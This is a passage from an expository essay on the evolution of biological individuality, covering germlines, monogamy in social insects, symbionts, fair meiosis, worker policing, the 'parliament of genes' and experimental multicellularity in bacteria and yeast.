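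Lineages with an early germline had more cell types for their size. The pattern came almost entirely from animals and disappeared when they were excluded. Volvocine algae are the only other group in the data with an early germline, and they have not become especially complex. A bottleneck in every generation had no significant relationship with either measure, although lineages with a strict bottleneck also tended to have an early germline.

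An early germline might help for reasons unrelated to conflict. Cells that must remain able to produce sperm or eggs may be less free to specialize, and reserving a few for reproduction would let the rest specialize. The 2024 data cannot separate this explanation from reduced conflict. The finding about bottlenecks is also hard to interpret, because an occasional bottleneck may be enough. *Hydra* usually reproduces by budding, but its occasional sexual generations restore clonality.

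The single-cell stage has rival explanations too. Sexual reproduction requires this stage because an egg and a sperm fuse into a single cell. But many asexual organisms also start from one cell. *Fragmentation modes and the evolution of life cycles* suggests that if large groups survive or reproduce better than small ones, releasing one cell at a time is favored because it keeps the parent group as large as possible. In this model, the bottleneck evolves without any conflict for it to reduce.

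*Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, by contrast, interprets a very wide range of biological structures as ways to align parts with wholes. That seems too generous. A bottleneck does reduce conflict, but its doing so today is weak evidence that it evolved for that reason. The comparative data give some support to a role for early germlines in animals, but little to the idea that complex bodies need a bottleneck in every generation.

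### Monogamy in the ancestors of social insects

In eusocial insects such as ants and honeybees, workers rear the queen's offspring and have few or none of their own. A colony starts as a family rather than a clone, but if the queen mates with only one male in her life, her daughters are on average as closely related to her later offspring as to their own, with a relatedness of one half. Natural selection then favors helping if a worker can rear even slightly more siblings than she could have reared offspring.

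This is harder when the queen has more mates. If *k* males each father an equal share, a worker's average relatedness to the queen's offspring is ¼ + 1/(4*k*), and she has to rear 2*k*/(*k* + 1) siblings for each offspring she gives up. That is 1.33 with two mates, 1.5 with three, and close to 2 with very many.

Jacobus Boomsma has argued that permanent worker castes could evolve only under strict lifetime monogamy. The main comparative evidence covers 267 species of social bees, wasps and ants. Biologists worked back from living species along the family tree and inferred that queens mated once at all eight origins of eusociality they could examine. Frequent multiple mating, with more than two effective mates per queen, evolved later. In all the species that have it, workers can no longer mate and reproduce sexually.

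*The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* objects that this does not show monogamy was the cause. If most ancestral species in the whole group mated once, we would expect the ancestors of the social species to have done so too. The objection weakens the evidence from the eight origins, but it doesn't explain why frequent multiple mating occurs only in species whose workers have lost the ability to mate.

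Another objection, in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, is that thousands of species with the same relatedness have remained solitary. This shows that relatedness is not sufficient for eusociality, but Hamilton's rule doesn't imply that it is. Under the rule, a worker must also rear more siblings than the offspring she gives up, and whether she can depends on the species' circumstances.

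Models mostly support a weaker claim than Boomsma's. An earlier mathematical analysis found no consistent effect of monogamy on worker sterility. Davies and Gardner (2018) revisited it in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, including genes that make workers partly sterile as well as genes with all-or-nothing effects, and concluded that monogamy does promote sterility. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* finds that eusociality could in principle evolve with two or three mates if colonies grew fast enough. But at the growth rate measured in the wasp *Polistes gallicus*, it could evolve only if females mated once and helpers worked for enough of the early season.

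In a 2024 simulation by Rees-Baylis, Pen and Kreider, eusociality evolved without monogamy when mothers could underfeed their young, which then stayed home as small helpers. Da Silva (2024), in *Eusocial workers must evolve before maternal control*, replies that underfeeding benefits a mother only if small offspring already tend to stay and help, because otherwise they leave and breed poorly. Boomsma (2025), in *Maternal manipulation in the social Hymenoptera*, adds that the monogamy hypothesis concerns only castes fixed before adulthood, which never evolved in the kind of bee the simulation represents. Monogamy probably made permanent castes much easier to evolve, but showing that monogamy was necessary is harder.

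Even strict monogamy leaves more room for conflict than clonality does. Bourke separates three decisions that a future worker faces:

| Decision | What the worker compares | Is there potential conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Help at home or leave to breed | Siblings (0.5) with her own offspring (0.5) | No |
| Develop as a worker or as a queen | A sister's offspring (0.25 or 0.375) with her own (0.5) | Yes, with the adults in the colony |
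| Keep or lose the ability to replace the queen | Siblings (0.5) with her own offspring (0.5) | Yes, with the queen and the other workers |

The numbers are relatedness values, and the higher one for a sister's offspring applies to ants, bees and wasps. If a worker replaces the queen, the worker gets offspring in place of equally related siblings, but the queen gets grandoffspring, related to her by only 0.25, in place of offspring. In a clone, all these values would be 1 and none of the decisions would cause conflict. Boomsma infers from the first decision that conflict played almost no part in the origin of worker castes. Bourke thinks the chance to replace the queen may have delayed their origin, especially in small colonies, where a worker was more likely to succeed her. Bourke also thinks conflict over whether a larva becomes a worker or a queen may often have stayed latent, because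 the adults probably had the power to decide.

Once workers can no longer mate, the colony becomes nearly their only way to pass on their genes. Queens can then mate with many males without the colony breaking up. A honeybee worker is less closely related to her nestmates than her ancestors were to theirs, but she cannot leave and start her own colony. She can still lay eggs that would become males, though other workers usually remove them.

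### Symbionts that travel with their host

Bacteria that live inside an insect are not related to it, so Hamilton's rule does not predict that they will help it. Whether selection favors helping depends on how they reach their next host. If they can spread from one adult to another, they may gain from multiplying in ways that harm the insect. Under vertical transmission, they pass only from a mother to her offspring, so they leave no descendants if she has none.

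Vertical transmission aligns the bacteria with the host, but they still compete with one another for places in the eggs. Frank suggests that a host can reduce this competition by setting aside a random sample of its bacteria for transmission early in development. The remaining bacteria, like body cells, can then spread their genes only by helping the host, which helps their relatives in the sample. Paul Buchner's 1965 review of insect symbionts described a common trend towards transmitting smaller subsets of symbionts from confined places in the body. Frank regards this trend as anecdotal support, and some insects do not separate the symbionts they transmit from the rest.

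Hosts also benefit if lineages from different parents don't mix. Most animals and plants inherit mitochondria from one parent, which keeps the mitochondria in a cell closely related. But this benefit may come too late to explain how inheritance from one parent evolved. Rolf Hoekstra pointed out that the mitochondria become less competitive only over many generations, so the first host to prevent mixing gains nothing from that change. It might gain immediately in other ways, such as by keeping out parasites that spread when lineages mix.

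Inheritance from one parent doesn't remove competition inside the cell. In some yeasts, shortened mitochondrial genomes copy themselves faster than complete ones and can become more common within a cell even though they reduce the cell's fitness.

Parts that share a route into the next generation can still conflict if one of them has a second route, as a plant's nuclear genes do through pollen.

### Fair meiosis as a lottery

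The genes in a nucleus also differ from one another, and the two versions of a gene on paired chromosomes compete directly for a place in each sperm or egg. Egbert Leigh argued in the 1970s that fair meiosis makes them cooperate by giving each the same chance of transmission. Frank calls this the first biological case that anyone understood as repression of competition within a group.

A gene's expected number of copies is its chance of entering each offspring multiplied by the number of offspring. A driving gene can gain by raising its chance even if it lowers the number of offspring. When the chance is fixed at one half, the gene can leave more copies only if the organism has more offspring. Frank compares this to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it.

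The lottery of meiosis can align the interests of genes however different they are, because it depends on equal chances of transmission and not on shared ancestry. New mutations can break the alignment within a clone, but they disturb the lottery only if they change the odds, as driving genes do. *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species* describes such genes as widespread in insects, fungi, plants and mammals. Still, Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, notes that transmission is fair for most genes in most of the sexual species studied.

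Recombination, the reshuffling of genes when sperm and eggs form, helps explain why. A gene close to a driver on the same chromosome is usually inherited with it, so it can share the driver's advantage for many generations. If recombination separates the two in 1% of generations, they have about a 90% chance of staying together for ten generations. Genes on different chromosomes separate half the time, which reduces that chance to about 0.1%.

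A gene on another chromosome gains no transmission from the driver, but it leaves fewer copies when the driver harms the animal. Ilan Eshel showed that selection on such genes always favours versions that bring the driver's transmission back towards one half. Selection on genes near the driver, however, can favour versions that distort its transmission further. In a species with many chromosomes, most genes are on a different chromosome from any given driver, and Leigh called this majority a "parliament of genes".

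Neighbouring genes do not always benefit, because a gene beside the ordinary version is passed on less often too. The barrier can also break down, as it has in the *t* block, where reversed stretches of DNA prevent recombination.

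## Policing and the suppression of cheating parts

Parts that share a fate have little to gain from competing with one another. When a part could gain from competing within the whole, other parts may remove or reduce that gain, which biologists call policing. For example, honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers have laid, and genes on one chromosome can silence a selfish gene on another.

Policing can make up for the lack of a shared fate. The bobtail squid keeps luminous bacteria in a special organ, and their light helps it hunt and hide. Young squid acquire these bacteria from their surroundings rather than inheriting them. Even so, Ågren, Davies and Foster report in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (2019) that the squid eliminates nearly all selfish behaviour among the bacteria, partly with enzymes that harm those that produce no light. But policing usually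 reduces the fitness of those that do it, so its evolution needs explaining too.

### Frank's model of mutual policing

Frank's model of competition within groups has a fuller version. Besides the effort *z* that a member puts into competing, it includes a second trait, *a*, the effort the member puts into policing the others. If competing has no direct cost to the competitor, a member's fitness is

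*w* = (1 − *ca*) × [*ā* + (1 − *ā*)*z*/*z̄*] × [1 − (1 − *ā*)*z̄*]

where *c* is the cost of policing and a bar marks the average in the group. The first factor is what a member has left after paying for its own policing. The second is its share of the group's resources. Policing ensures that the members divide a fraction *ā* of these equally, and they compete for the rest. The third factor is the group's output, which falls with the competition that policing fails to repress.

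Without policing, competition settles at 1 − *r* and each member's fitness is *r*, its relatedness to the group. (Relatedness here counts the member itself as part of the group, so it is 1/*n* in a group of *n* unrelated members.) Now suppose a mutation makes its carriers police a little. For each unit of policing, a carrier loses a fraction *c* of its fitness, which is *cr*. The average level of policing in its group rises by *r*, and each unit of that average raises the group's output by the amount of competition, 1 − *r*. The carrier therefore gains *r*(1 − *r*). Policing spreads when this gain exceeds the cost, which simplifies to

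*r* < 1 − *c*

With a cost of 0.3, policing spreads if relatedness is below 0.7:

| Relatedness | Competition without policing | Cost of policing | Gain from policing | Does policing spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.09 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.16 | No |

Close relatives already restrain themselves, so policing would prevent little competition among them, and because each member's fitness is already high, it would give up more by contributing to policing. Among distant relatives, competition destroys most of the group's output, so policing can recover more of it and each member gives up less by contributing.

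Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, show that selection within groups works against policing and selection among groups favours it, as they do with altruism. A member that doesn't police benefits as much as the others from reduced competition in the group, but gives up nothing to police. At any given level of competition, higher relatedness makes policing easier to evolve. Frank's formula gives the same result, because if we hold competition fixed at *z̄*, policing spreads when *r* *z̄* > *c*(1 − *z̄*). Low relatedness favours policing only indirectly, by allowing competition to increase. Brandvain and Wade also found that police and non-police can coexist stably, and that few species would last long enough to reach the end point Frank predicts.

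Frank's formula assumes that policing takes away a fraction of an individual's fitness, so the loss is smallest where competition has already lowered everyone's fitness. El Mouden, West and Gardner question this assumption in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*. If policing instead reduces fitness by a fixed amount *c*, then by the same calculation it spreads only when *c* < *r*(1 − *r*). When *c* is 0.1, relatedness must be between 0.11 and 0.89, and when *c* is above 0.25, policing never spreads. El Mouden and colleagues likewise find that, without Frank's assumption, policing does best at intermediate relatedness, and that large groups make it less likely to evolve. With the fixed loss, a group of 100 unrelated members would evolve policing only if *c* were below 0.01, because each member gets so little of the benefit it provides. Policing is easier to maintain than to start,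 but they think it may be harder to evolve than Frank's model suggested.

Ågren and colleagues built separate models of systems ranging from replicating molecules to plants and their pollinators. Policing evolved under a wide range of conditions in every model, but less readily when it greatly reduced the enforcer's own fitness. These results are a serious objection to Frank's threshold, though not to his general idea about policing.

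Policing doesn't necessarily make the parts less competitive. Frank finds that when members lose nothing by competing, policing leads them to compete harder, because some of their effort now goes into evading the policing. The group stays productive only as long as the policing continues. He compares such members to deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure makes them explode at the surface. When members do lose something by competing, strong policing reduces competition, since little is left to gain. In another version of the model, where members differ in strength, policing takes a smaller share of what strong members have, so they do most of it, and members only somewhat weaker than average do none.

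### Worker policing in bees and wasps

Policing is best studied in worker insects. In many ants, bees and wasps, a worker can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. She is more closely related to her own sons than to any other males in the colony, so selection favours laying. Whether selection also favours stopping other workers from laying depends on how many males the queen has mated with.

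Frank sets a worker's relatedness to the queen's sons at ½ and to other workers' sons at ¼ + 1/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of males the queen has mated with. (These values for males are twice those used earlier for the decisions of future workers, but only the comparison matters.) With one mate, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is ¾, so she benefits if he replaces one of the queen's sons. With two mates, the values are equal. With ten, her relatedness to another worker's son is 0.3, and she benefits from eating the egg he would hatch from if one of the queen's sons takes his place.

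Low relatedness favours policing here because the worker gains when policing makes the males the colony rears more closely related to her, even if the colony produces no more offspring. In the model of mutual policing, low relatedness favours policing for a different reason.

Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers would lay eggs if nobody stopped them. Suppose *e* workers lay and do no other work, while *w* workers keep the colony running. One more layer replaces some of the males with her own sons, but she competes with the existing layers, so her gain is (1 − *R*)/*e*, where *R* is the relatedness among workers. The colony loses her labour, which costs her 2*R*/*w*. The two balance when the share of workers that lay is

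(1 − *R*)/(1 + *R*)

Without policing, the predicted share of workers that lay eggs is 14% if the queen mates once, 33% if she mates twice and 54% if she mates ten times, as honeybee queens do on average. A similar calculation predicts how many female larvae would become queens if they could choose.

| | Predicted without policing | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee workers that lay eggs, in colonies without a queen | 54% | About 40% |
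| Honeybee workers that lay eggs, in colonies with a queen | 54% | 0.01–0.1% |
| Honeybee larvae that become queens | 56% | 0.01% |
| *Melipona* larvae that become queens | 20% | Up to 20% |

In honeybee colonies with a queen, workers remove 99% of the eggs other workers lay, according to *Differential Proteomics in Dequeened Honeybee Colonies Reveals Lower Viral Load in Hemolymph*. A worker who lays therefore gains almost no offspring and loses time for other work. *When Resistance Is Useless* calls the resulting restraint "acquiescence". When the queen dies and the colony cannot replace her, policing stops and many workers begin to lay.

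Adult honeybees also control which larvae become queens, because a queen needs a larger cell and richer food. In the stingless bee *Melipona*, queens and workers are the same size and grow in identical closed cells, so the adults can't control a larva's fate. The adults kill surplus queens after they emerge, but by then the colony has already lost the workers those larvae could have become.

Losing a queen changes more than policing, because the colony is dying and has no more of her brood to rear. Comparisons among colonies that still have queens are therefore better evidence. Wenseleers and Ratnieks, in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared the honeybee and nine species of wasp and found that fewer workers lay eggs in species that kill worker-laid eggs more effectively. In these colonies, workers are more likely to lay where they are more closely related, contrary to what one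 would expect from Hamilton's rule alone. In colonies without queens, closely related workers lay less. Ratnieks and Wenseleers infer that the extreme restraint of honeybee workers comes from policing, while kinship accounts for the partial restraint that remains without it.

Biologists have disagreed about why workers police one another. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* contrasts two explanations, one based on relatedness and the other on efficiency, in which workers stop one another from laying eggs because it harms the colony. It analyzed 50 species and found no apparent effect of relatedness on how many males were workers' sons. A later comparison of 90 species did find an effect. Workers' sons make up 0.14% of males where workers are more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% where they are more closely related to other workers' sons.

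Still, relatedness leaves much of the variation unexplained. Hornet workers police even though their queens usually mate once. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that *Camponotus floridanus* workers police in large colonies but not in new ones, although relatedness is the same in both. A simple efficiency explanation doesn't fit either, because egg-laying by workers would do the most damage in a small colony. But workers in new colonies don't seem to lay eggs, so there may be nothing to police.

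All this evidence comes from species that already have workers, and Ratnieks and Wenseleers find little sign that coercion created the worker caste. Bourke thinks policing may have mattered more after workers evolved. By reducing the harm from conflict, it could have allowed colonies to grow, and a single worker has less chance of overpowering the rest in a large colony.

### The parliament of genes

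Leigh's "parliament of genes" can police selfish genes because it has so many genes that one is likely to mutate into a suppressor. He called the minority that gains from a selfish gene a "cabal" and the majority that loses the "commonwealth". *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) models this argument.

Their model concerns distorters, genes that gain by shifting some trait away from the value that is best for the organism. An X chromosome that makes a male have mostly daughters is an example. Let *k* be the size of the shift. An animal with one copy of the distorter passes it to a share (1 + *t*)/2 of its offspring, where *t* is the transmission advantage, but has a fraction *c* fewer offspring. (In this model, *c* is the cost of the distortion, not of policing.) While the distorter is rare, each copy leaves (1 − *c*)(1 + *t*) copies on average. This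 is more than one, so the distorter spreads, when

*c* < *t*(1 − *c*)

Without a suppressor, the distorter spreads until every animal has it. Now suppose a suppressor arises on another chromosome, where it doesn't share the distorter's transmission advantage. It switches the distorter off, so its carriers avoid the fitness loss *c*, but suppression itself also reduces their fitness. The suppressor spreads whenever that reduction is smaller than *c*.

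In one of their examples, suppression costs 0.15, *t* is 0.87*k* and *c* is 0.9*k*^1.5, so harm grows faster than the transmission advantage.

| Strength *k* | Share of offspring that inherit it | Cost *c* | *t*(1 − *c*) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 59% | 0.08 | 0.16 | Spreads, and stays because suppression would cost more |
| 0.4 | 67% | 0.23 | 0.27 | Spreads, then a suppressor removes it |
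| 0.6 | 76% | 0.42 | 0.30 | Cannot spread even without a suppressor |

The threshold for suppression is near *k* = 0.30, where the distorter also reduces fitness by 0.15. Above it, stronger distorters generally disappear faster because the suppressor has a bigger advantage. The distorter dies out if the suppressor acts only when a distorter is present, but it can remain in the population, silent and harmless, if the suppressor acts all the time.

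Scott and West also let distorters evolve. Stronger versions displace weaker ones until the harm from any further gain in transmission would cancel the benefit. They argue that this usually carries distorters past the threshold and leads to their suppression, but the outcome depends on the parameter values. With the formulas in the example, a distorter that evolves in small steps would stop at a *k* of about 0.301, just below the threshold of 0.303. A larger mutation could carry it past the threshold. If suppression reduced fitness by 0.10, the threshold would fall to 0.23 and the distorter would pass it easily.

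These calculations assume that a suppressor soon turns up. To relax this, Scott and West modelled an arms race across the whole genome, in which new distorters keep arising in the cabal and new suppressors in the commonwealth. If θ is the cabal's share of the genes, the average distortion over time is roughly

*k* × θ/(1 − θ) × (rate of new distorters per gene)/(rate of new suppressors per gene)

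The average distortion is the strength of a distorter, *k*, multiplied by the share of the time for which one is active. A larger genome or a higher mutation rate doesn't change this average, because it speeds up the appearance of distorters and suppressors equally. In human females, the genes that would gain from a bias towards daughters, on the X chromosomes and in the mitochondria, make up about 4% of the total. If distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion is about 4% of *k*. For genes on the fruit fly's Y chromosome, which would gain from a bias towards sons, it is about 0.1% of *k*.

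They checked this with simulations in which mutations arose at random and several distorters could be active together. Each result averaged 36 runs of 30,000 generations. When the cabal held 10% of the genes, distortion stayed low and genome size hardly affected it. When the cabal held half, distortion was much greater, and the effect of genome size depended on the type of distorter. Simple distorters interfered with one another, so a larger genome had less distortion, while more sophisticated ones reinforced one another, so a larger genome had more. When distorters could also evolve, they became stronger and suppressors removed them sooner, which brought average distortion back towards the formula's prediction.

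The conclusion rests on three assumptions. The most important is that suppressors arise readily. If they arose a tenth as often per gene as distorters, the average distortion with a 4% cabal would be about 42% of *k* instead of 4%. Most genes must also benefit from suppression, which is partly true by definition, because Scott and West take the organism's interest to be whatever the majority of its genes would gain from. Finally, suppression must reduce the organism's fitness only slightly. They think this is usually the case, since a cell can destroy a distorter's RNA before making any protein from it, as one fruit fly suppressor does. Even then, an organism could carry several weak distorters of different traits, each too mild for selection to favor suppressing it, and the harm could add up.

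### Distorters that persist

Suppression can evolve very fast. Bacteria called *Wolbachia* kill male eggs in the great eggfly butterfly and can reduce males to a few percent of the population, yet Ågren and colleagues report that a nuclear gene restored male survival within a few generations. An X-chromosome driver called *Paris* spread from southeast Africa through populations of the fly *Drosophila simulans* over two decades. Price and colleagues report that suppressors spread only years after it and restored the normal sex ratio.

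But some drivers, such as the *t* haplotype in mice, have persisted for a very long time without any known suppressor. Scott and West's model doesn't cover *t*, because *t* gains by disabling rival sperm, which doesn't require changing any trait of the mouse. The driving X chromosome of *Drosophila pseudoobscura* is a more direct challenge to the model, since X chromosomes that bias the sex ratio are one of the cases they model in detail.

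This X chromosome is more than a million years old, and most of the genome should gain from suppressing it. Yet large studies in the 1940s, 1970s, 1980s and 2010s found no suppressor, and they should have found one if it existed. The chromosome's frequency is about 30% near the US-Mexico border and zero in Canada, a pattern that has not changed for at least 80 years.

Price and colleagues reject several explanations for why the driver remains unsuppressed. It probably does enough harm to favour suppressors, since it reduces fertility and biases sex ratios. The species can evolve suppressors, because a subspecies in Colombia has completely suppressed a younger driver. Bad luck is also unlikely, because populations are large and suppressors have had a long time to evolve. Price and colleagues suggest instead that the driver won an arms race. It lies in reversed stretches of DNA that keep more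 than 2,100 genes together, where defences against one suppressor after another may have accumulated. Suppressors that no longer worked but still harmed their carriers would have disappeared, and a new suppressor would have to overcome all the accumulated defences. This is speculative, because nobody has identified the genes responsible. Price and colleagues also point out that defences against vanished suppressors should themselves decay.

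The assumption that suppressors arise readily can fail for a very long time. This doesn't refute Scott and West, who claim only that suppression is the usual outcome, but it is hard to say how usual. Suppressed distorters often stay hidden until someone crosses two populations or species and separates the distorter from its suppressor, so the known distorters probably include too many unsuppressed ones. Extinction would bias the sample the other way, because a distorter that drove its population extinct would have left nothing to study.

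### What policing needs

Ågren and colleagues describe the selfishness an individual experiences as the sum of its partners' selfishness, with each partner weighted by how much the two interact. Policing can reduce the selfishness itself, as when workers of the ant *Dinoponera quadriceps* hold down a nestmate that challenges the breeding female. It can also reduce the interaction, as soybean plants do when they cut resources to root nodules whose bacteria supply no nitrogen.

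The police have to detect cheating, or a reliable sign of it. Honeybees recognise worker-laid eggs partly by their chemistry. According to *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control*, workers in rare "anarchistic" lineages lay eggs with high levels of queen-like chemicals, which presumably helps the eggs escape detection. Cape honeybee workers imitate a queen so well that they can take over reproduction in colonies of another subspecies. Policing therefore selects both for restraint and for cheats that are hard to detect, and penalties in AI training raise a similar problem.

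Policing also has to benefit the members that do it, or their relatives. A benefit to the whole is not enough, because members that don't police share it too. A suppressor gene benefits at once, since its carriers escape the distorter's harm. In another of Frank's models, the benefit comes later. Cooperative members expel selfish ones at a loss to themselves and benefit only from the calmer group that remains, so policing spreads more easily the more that later period counts. Sometimes the benefit comes only through relatives. Elephant cells have several copies of the *TP53* gene and kill themselves after DNA damage much more readily than human cells do. A cell that dies this way leaves no descendants, but it protects its relatives in the rest of the body.

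Finally, policing has to harm the police less than the cheating it prevents would harm them or their relatives. Cheating that does less harm than policing would can persist even if it is easy to detect. This matters to genetic engineers who want to use gene drives to spread a gene through wild mosquitoes, for example to stop them carrying malaria. If the drive harms the mosquitoes, suppressors are likely to evolve quickly. Ågren and colleagues think the best prospects are drives that cannot easily be suppressed, or that harm the mosquito less than suppression would.

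## How a group becomes a unit of selection in its own right

Shared fate and policing explain how parts keep working for a whole once it exists. The origin of the whole is harder to explain. Selection among bodies can favour a bottleneck or an early germline, but only if bodies already produce offspring bodies that resemble them, and the first clumps of cells presumably didn't.

Clarke (2014), in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, describes a major transition as a population's change from State One to State Two. In State One, separate units such as free-living cells meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. In State Two, groups of those units meet the conditions instead, and the members of a group no longer have heritable differences in fitness. Clarke treats State Two as an ideal that real organisms almost never reach, and some lineages may be stable between the two states.

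### The stages of a transition

Bourke divides a transition into three overlapping stages: individuals form a group, something keeps the group stable, and the group becomes more complex as its members divide reproduction and other work among themselves. In his 2006 book *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, Okasha argued that the meaning of "group fitness" changes during a transition.

At first, a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members, as in MLS1. Later, groups produce new groups in proportion to their members' fitness, so a group whose cells leave 10% more offspring also produces 10% more groups. In the last stage this proportion no longer holds, and a group of slowly dividing cells may produce more groups than its neighbours because it lasts longer or releases more founders. Selection is then MLS2, in which a group's fitness is the number of offspring groups it produces.

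Some larger units in biology did not arise this way. A liver is made of cells, but livers evolved through specialization inside existing animals, not from free-living cells joining together. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, Okasha therefore leaves organs and tissues out of the hierarchy that transitions produce, although most textbook lists of biological levels would include them.

Clarke criticizes biologists for concentrating on why cheats don't destroy a new group while taking it for granted that groups form and that grouping is beneficial, though neither is obvious. A clump of cells, for example, has to deal with its own waste and has no ready-made way to reproduce as a clump. There is also a circularity, because group reproduction looks like an adaptation of groups, but selection among groups cannot produce adaptations until groups reproduce.

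### Michod's export of fitness

Michod describes a transition as an export of fitness from cells to the group. A free-living cell has to both survive and reproduce, but the cells of a group can specialize. Colonies of the green alga *Volvox*, for example, have a few large reproductive cells and many small ones that swim.

In a simple version of Michod's model, a cell's fitness is its fecundity multiplied by its viability, and a group's fitness is its members' total fecundity multiplied by their total viability. Suppose a generalist cell scores 0.4 on both fecundity and viability, while a specialist scores 1 on one and 0 on the other.

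| Group of two cells | Fitness of each cell | Fitness of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Two generalists | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| One specialist of each kind | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 |

Specialization makes the group fitter and leaves its cells with no fitness of their own. Michod and others called this decoupling, and biologists began to use it as a sign that a transition was complete.

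*Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022) argues that the fitness of cells and the fitness of the groups they form can never diverge if both are measured over the same period and in the same conditions. Suppose groups always grow to 1,000 cells before they reproduce, and the number of groups triples in each cycle. Then 100 groups with 100,000 cells in total become 300 groups with 300,000 cells, so the number of cells also triples. Cells and groups also multiply at the same rate whenever the population settles into a stable mixture of group sizes.

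Bourrat and colleagues argue that decoupling appears when researchers count groups over a whole life cycle but count cells over only part of one, or in a different environment. A cell line can divide slowly during a day in broth and still leave more descendants over several cycles because its groups survive. They compare this to giving one of two identical plants more resources. That plant will make more seeds, but it is not fitter in any sense that matters to natural selection.

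The zeros in the table are the fitness each specialist would have alone, which Michod and Shelton later made explicit as solitary fitness. Inside the group, the reproductive specialist does leave descendants. Bourrat and colleagues reply that nothing can pass from a hypothetical quantity to an actual one. They add that nobody has settled how to measure solitary fitness. One could shake the culture so that groups cannot form, or engineer mutants that cannot form them, but it is unclear whether either method would give the right number.

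The critics are right that fitness does not literally move from cells to groups, and that Okasha's last stage cannot consist of cell fitness and group fitness diverging in the long run. But his broader point still holds, because groups do go from not reproducing to reproducing. Solitary fitness also remains a reasonable measure of how far cells have come to depend on the group, whatever one calls the change.

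Bourrat and colleagues propose using the breaking of trade-offs between traits, rather than decoupling, as a marker of a transition. Early in a transition, cells typically give up one thing for another, such as fast growth for a longer-lasting group. Later, the group may escape a trade-off that no single cell could. For instance, photosynthesis releases oxygen, which disables the enzyme that bacteria use to capture nitrogen from the air. Some cyanobacteria that live as chains of cells do both at once because a few cells in the chain capture nitrogen instead of photosynthesizing.

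### When the environment makes groups reproduce

In 2020, Black, Bourrat and Rainey proposed ecological scaffolding as a way out of the circularity. In their account, the environment can make groups reproduce before the groups can do so themselves.

*Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* illustrates this with reeds in a pond. Suppose a mat of bacteria grows around each reed. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate, so the mats can differ. When a mat dies, a few cells from another reed may recolonize its reed, which amounts to reproduction. Because only a few cells start the new mat, it tends to resemble the one they came from. The mats now meet Lewontin's conditions, although no cell has evolved anything to bring this about.

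This can reverse the direction of evolution. Suppose fast-growing cells exhaust the food around their reed in five days and then mostly die, while slow-growing cells take fifteen. If cells disperse to empty reeds every ten days, most colonists will come from mats of slow growers, which are still full of living cells. Slow growth can then spread even though fast growers outgrow slow growers wherever the two share a reed. Over several rounds of dispersal the slow growers leave more descendants, though they would seem to have sacrificed their fitness for the group to an observer who measured only growth within a mat. If cells instead disperse every three days, fast growers will supply more of the colonists.

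For a transition to follow, the groups have to outlast the scaffold. *Design for an Individual* (Watson, Levin and Buckley, 2022) describes how they might. While the reeds hold cells together, selection can favour traits that make neighbours useful to one another. Once they are, selection can favour traits that keep them together, such as stickiness, and the reeds are then no longer needed.

Watson and colleagues also point out two weaknesses in the account. It depends on first finding the right surroundings, and it doesn't guarantee the last step, because cells that can change how they group might instead evolve to leave.

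### Cheating bacteria as a germ line

Researchers can try this in the laboratory with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In a tube of still broth, mutants that produce a kind of glue stick together in a floating mat. According to *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of clonal multicellular life cycles*, the mat gets exclusive access to oxygen, and once it covers the surface, the single cells in the broth below die out.

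Making glue takes resources away from growth, so new mutants that stop making it grow faster while the mat holds them up. As they multiply, the mat weakens and eventually sinks. On the usual view, these mutants are cheats, and the process ends when the group is destroyed.

Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, asked whether the cheats could serve as a germ line. In one treatment, a mat could reproduce only through its cheats, which the researchers moved to fresh broth. The cheats then had to give rise to glue-makers before a new mat could form. In the other treatment, the researchers removed the cheats and founded each new mat from glue-makers. In both treatments, descendants of surviving mats replaced the mats that failed, so selection favoured mats that lasted and could produce successors.

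A developmental switch between the two kinds of cell evolved in the treatment that relied on cheats, but not in the one where the researchers removed them. *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Tuning of Proto-Developmental Life Cycles*, which models the same system, suggests why. Glue-makers create conditions that favour cheats, and if cheats in turn create conditions that favour glue-makers, selection strongly favours lineages that switch quickly between the two. How often such cycles occur in nature is unknown.

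The measurements compared 15 ancestral lineages with 14 evolved ones. The evolved mats were more likely to persist for a generation when competing with an ancestral strain, but they contained fewer cells. In 2014, Hammerschmidt and colleagues took this as evidence that the fitness of the mats had become decoupled from that of the cells. Hammerschmidt and two of those colleagues, Caroline Rose and Paul Rainey, later joined Bourrat in rejecting that interpretation. They had measured the success of mats over a full generation, but the success of cells only within the development of a single mat. The proper test would have been to count both over several generations, which they considered practically impossible.

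The reinterpretation affects the experiment's conclusions about fitness more than its conclusions about life cycles. Mats improved at persisting, and a switch evolved that served the new life cycle. But the researchers imposed that life cycle by moving cells from tube to tube, so they were the scaffold. The experiment doesn't show that mats could have acquired a life cycle without the researchers.

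### Snowflake yeast

Baker's yeast normally lives as single cells. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, William Ratcliff and colleagues (2012) let ten populations stand for a short time each day and transferred only the cells that had sunk fastest. Clumps sink faster than single cells. Within 60 days, all ten populations had evolved branching, snowflake-shaped clusters, in which daughter cells stay attached to their mothers after division.

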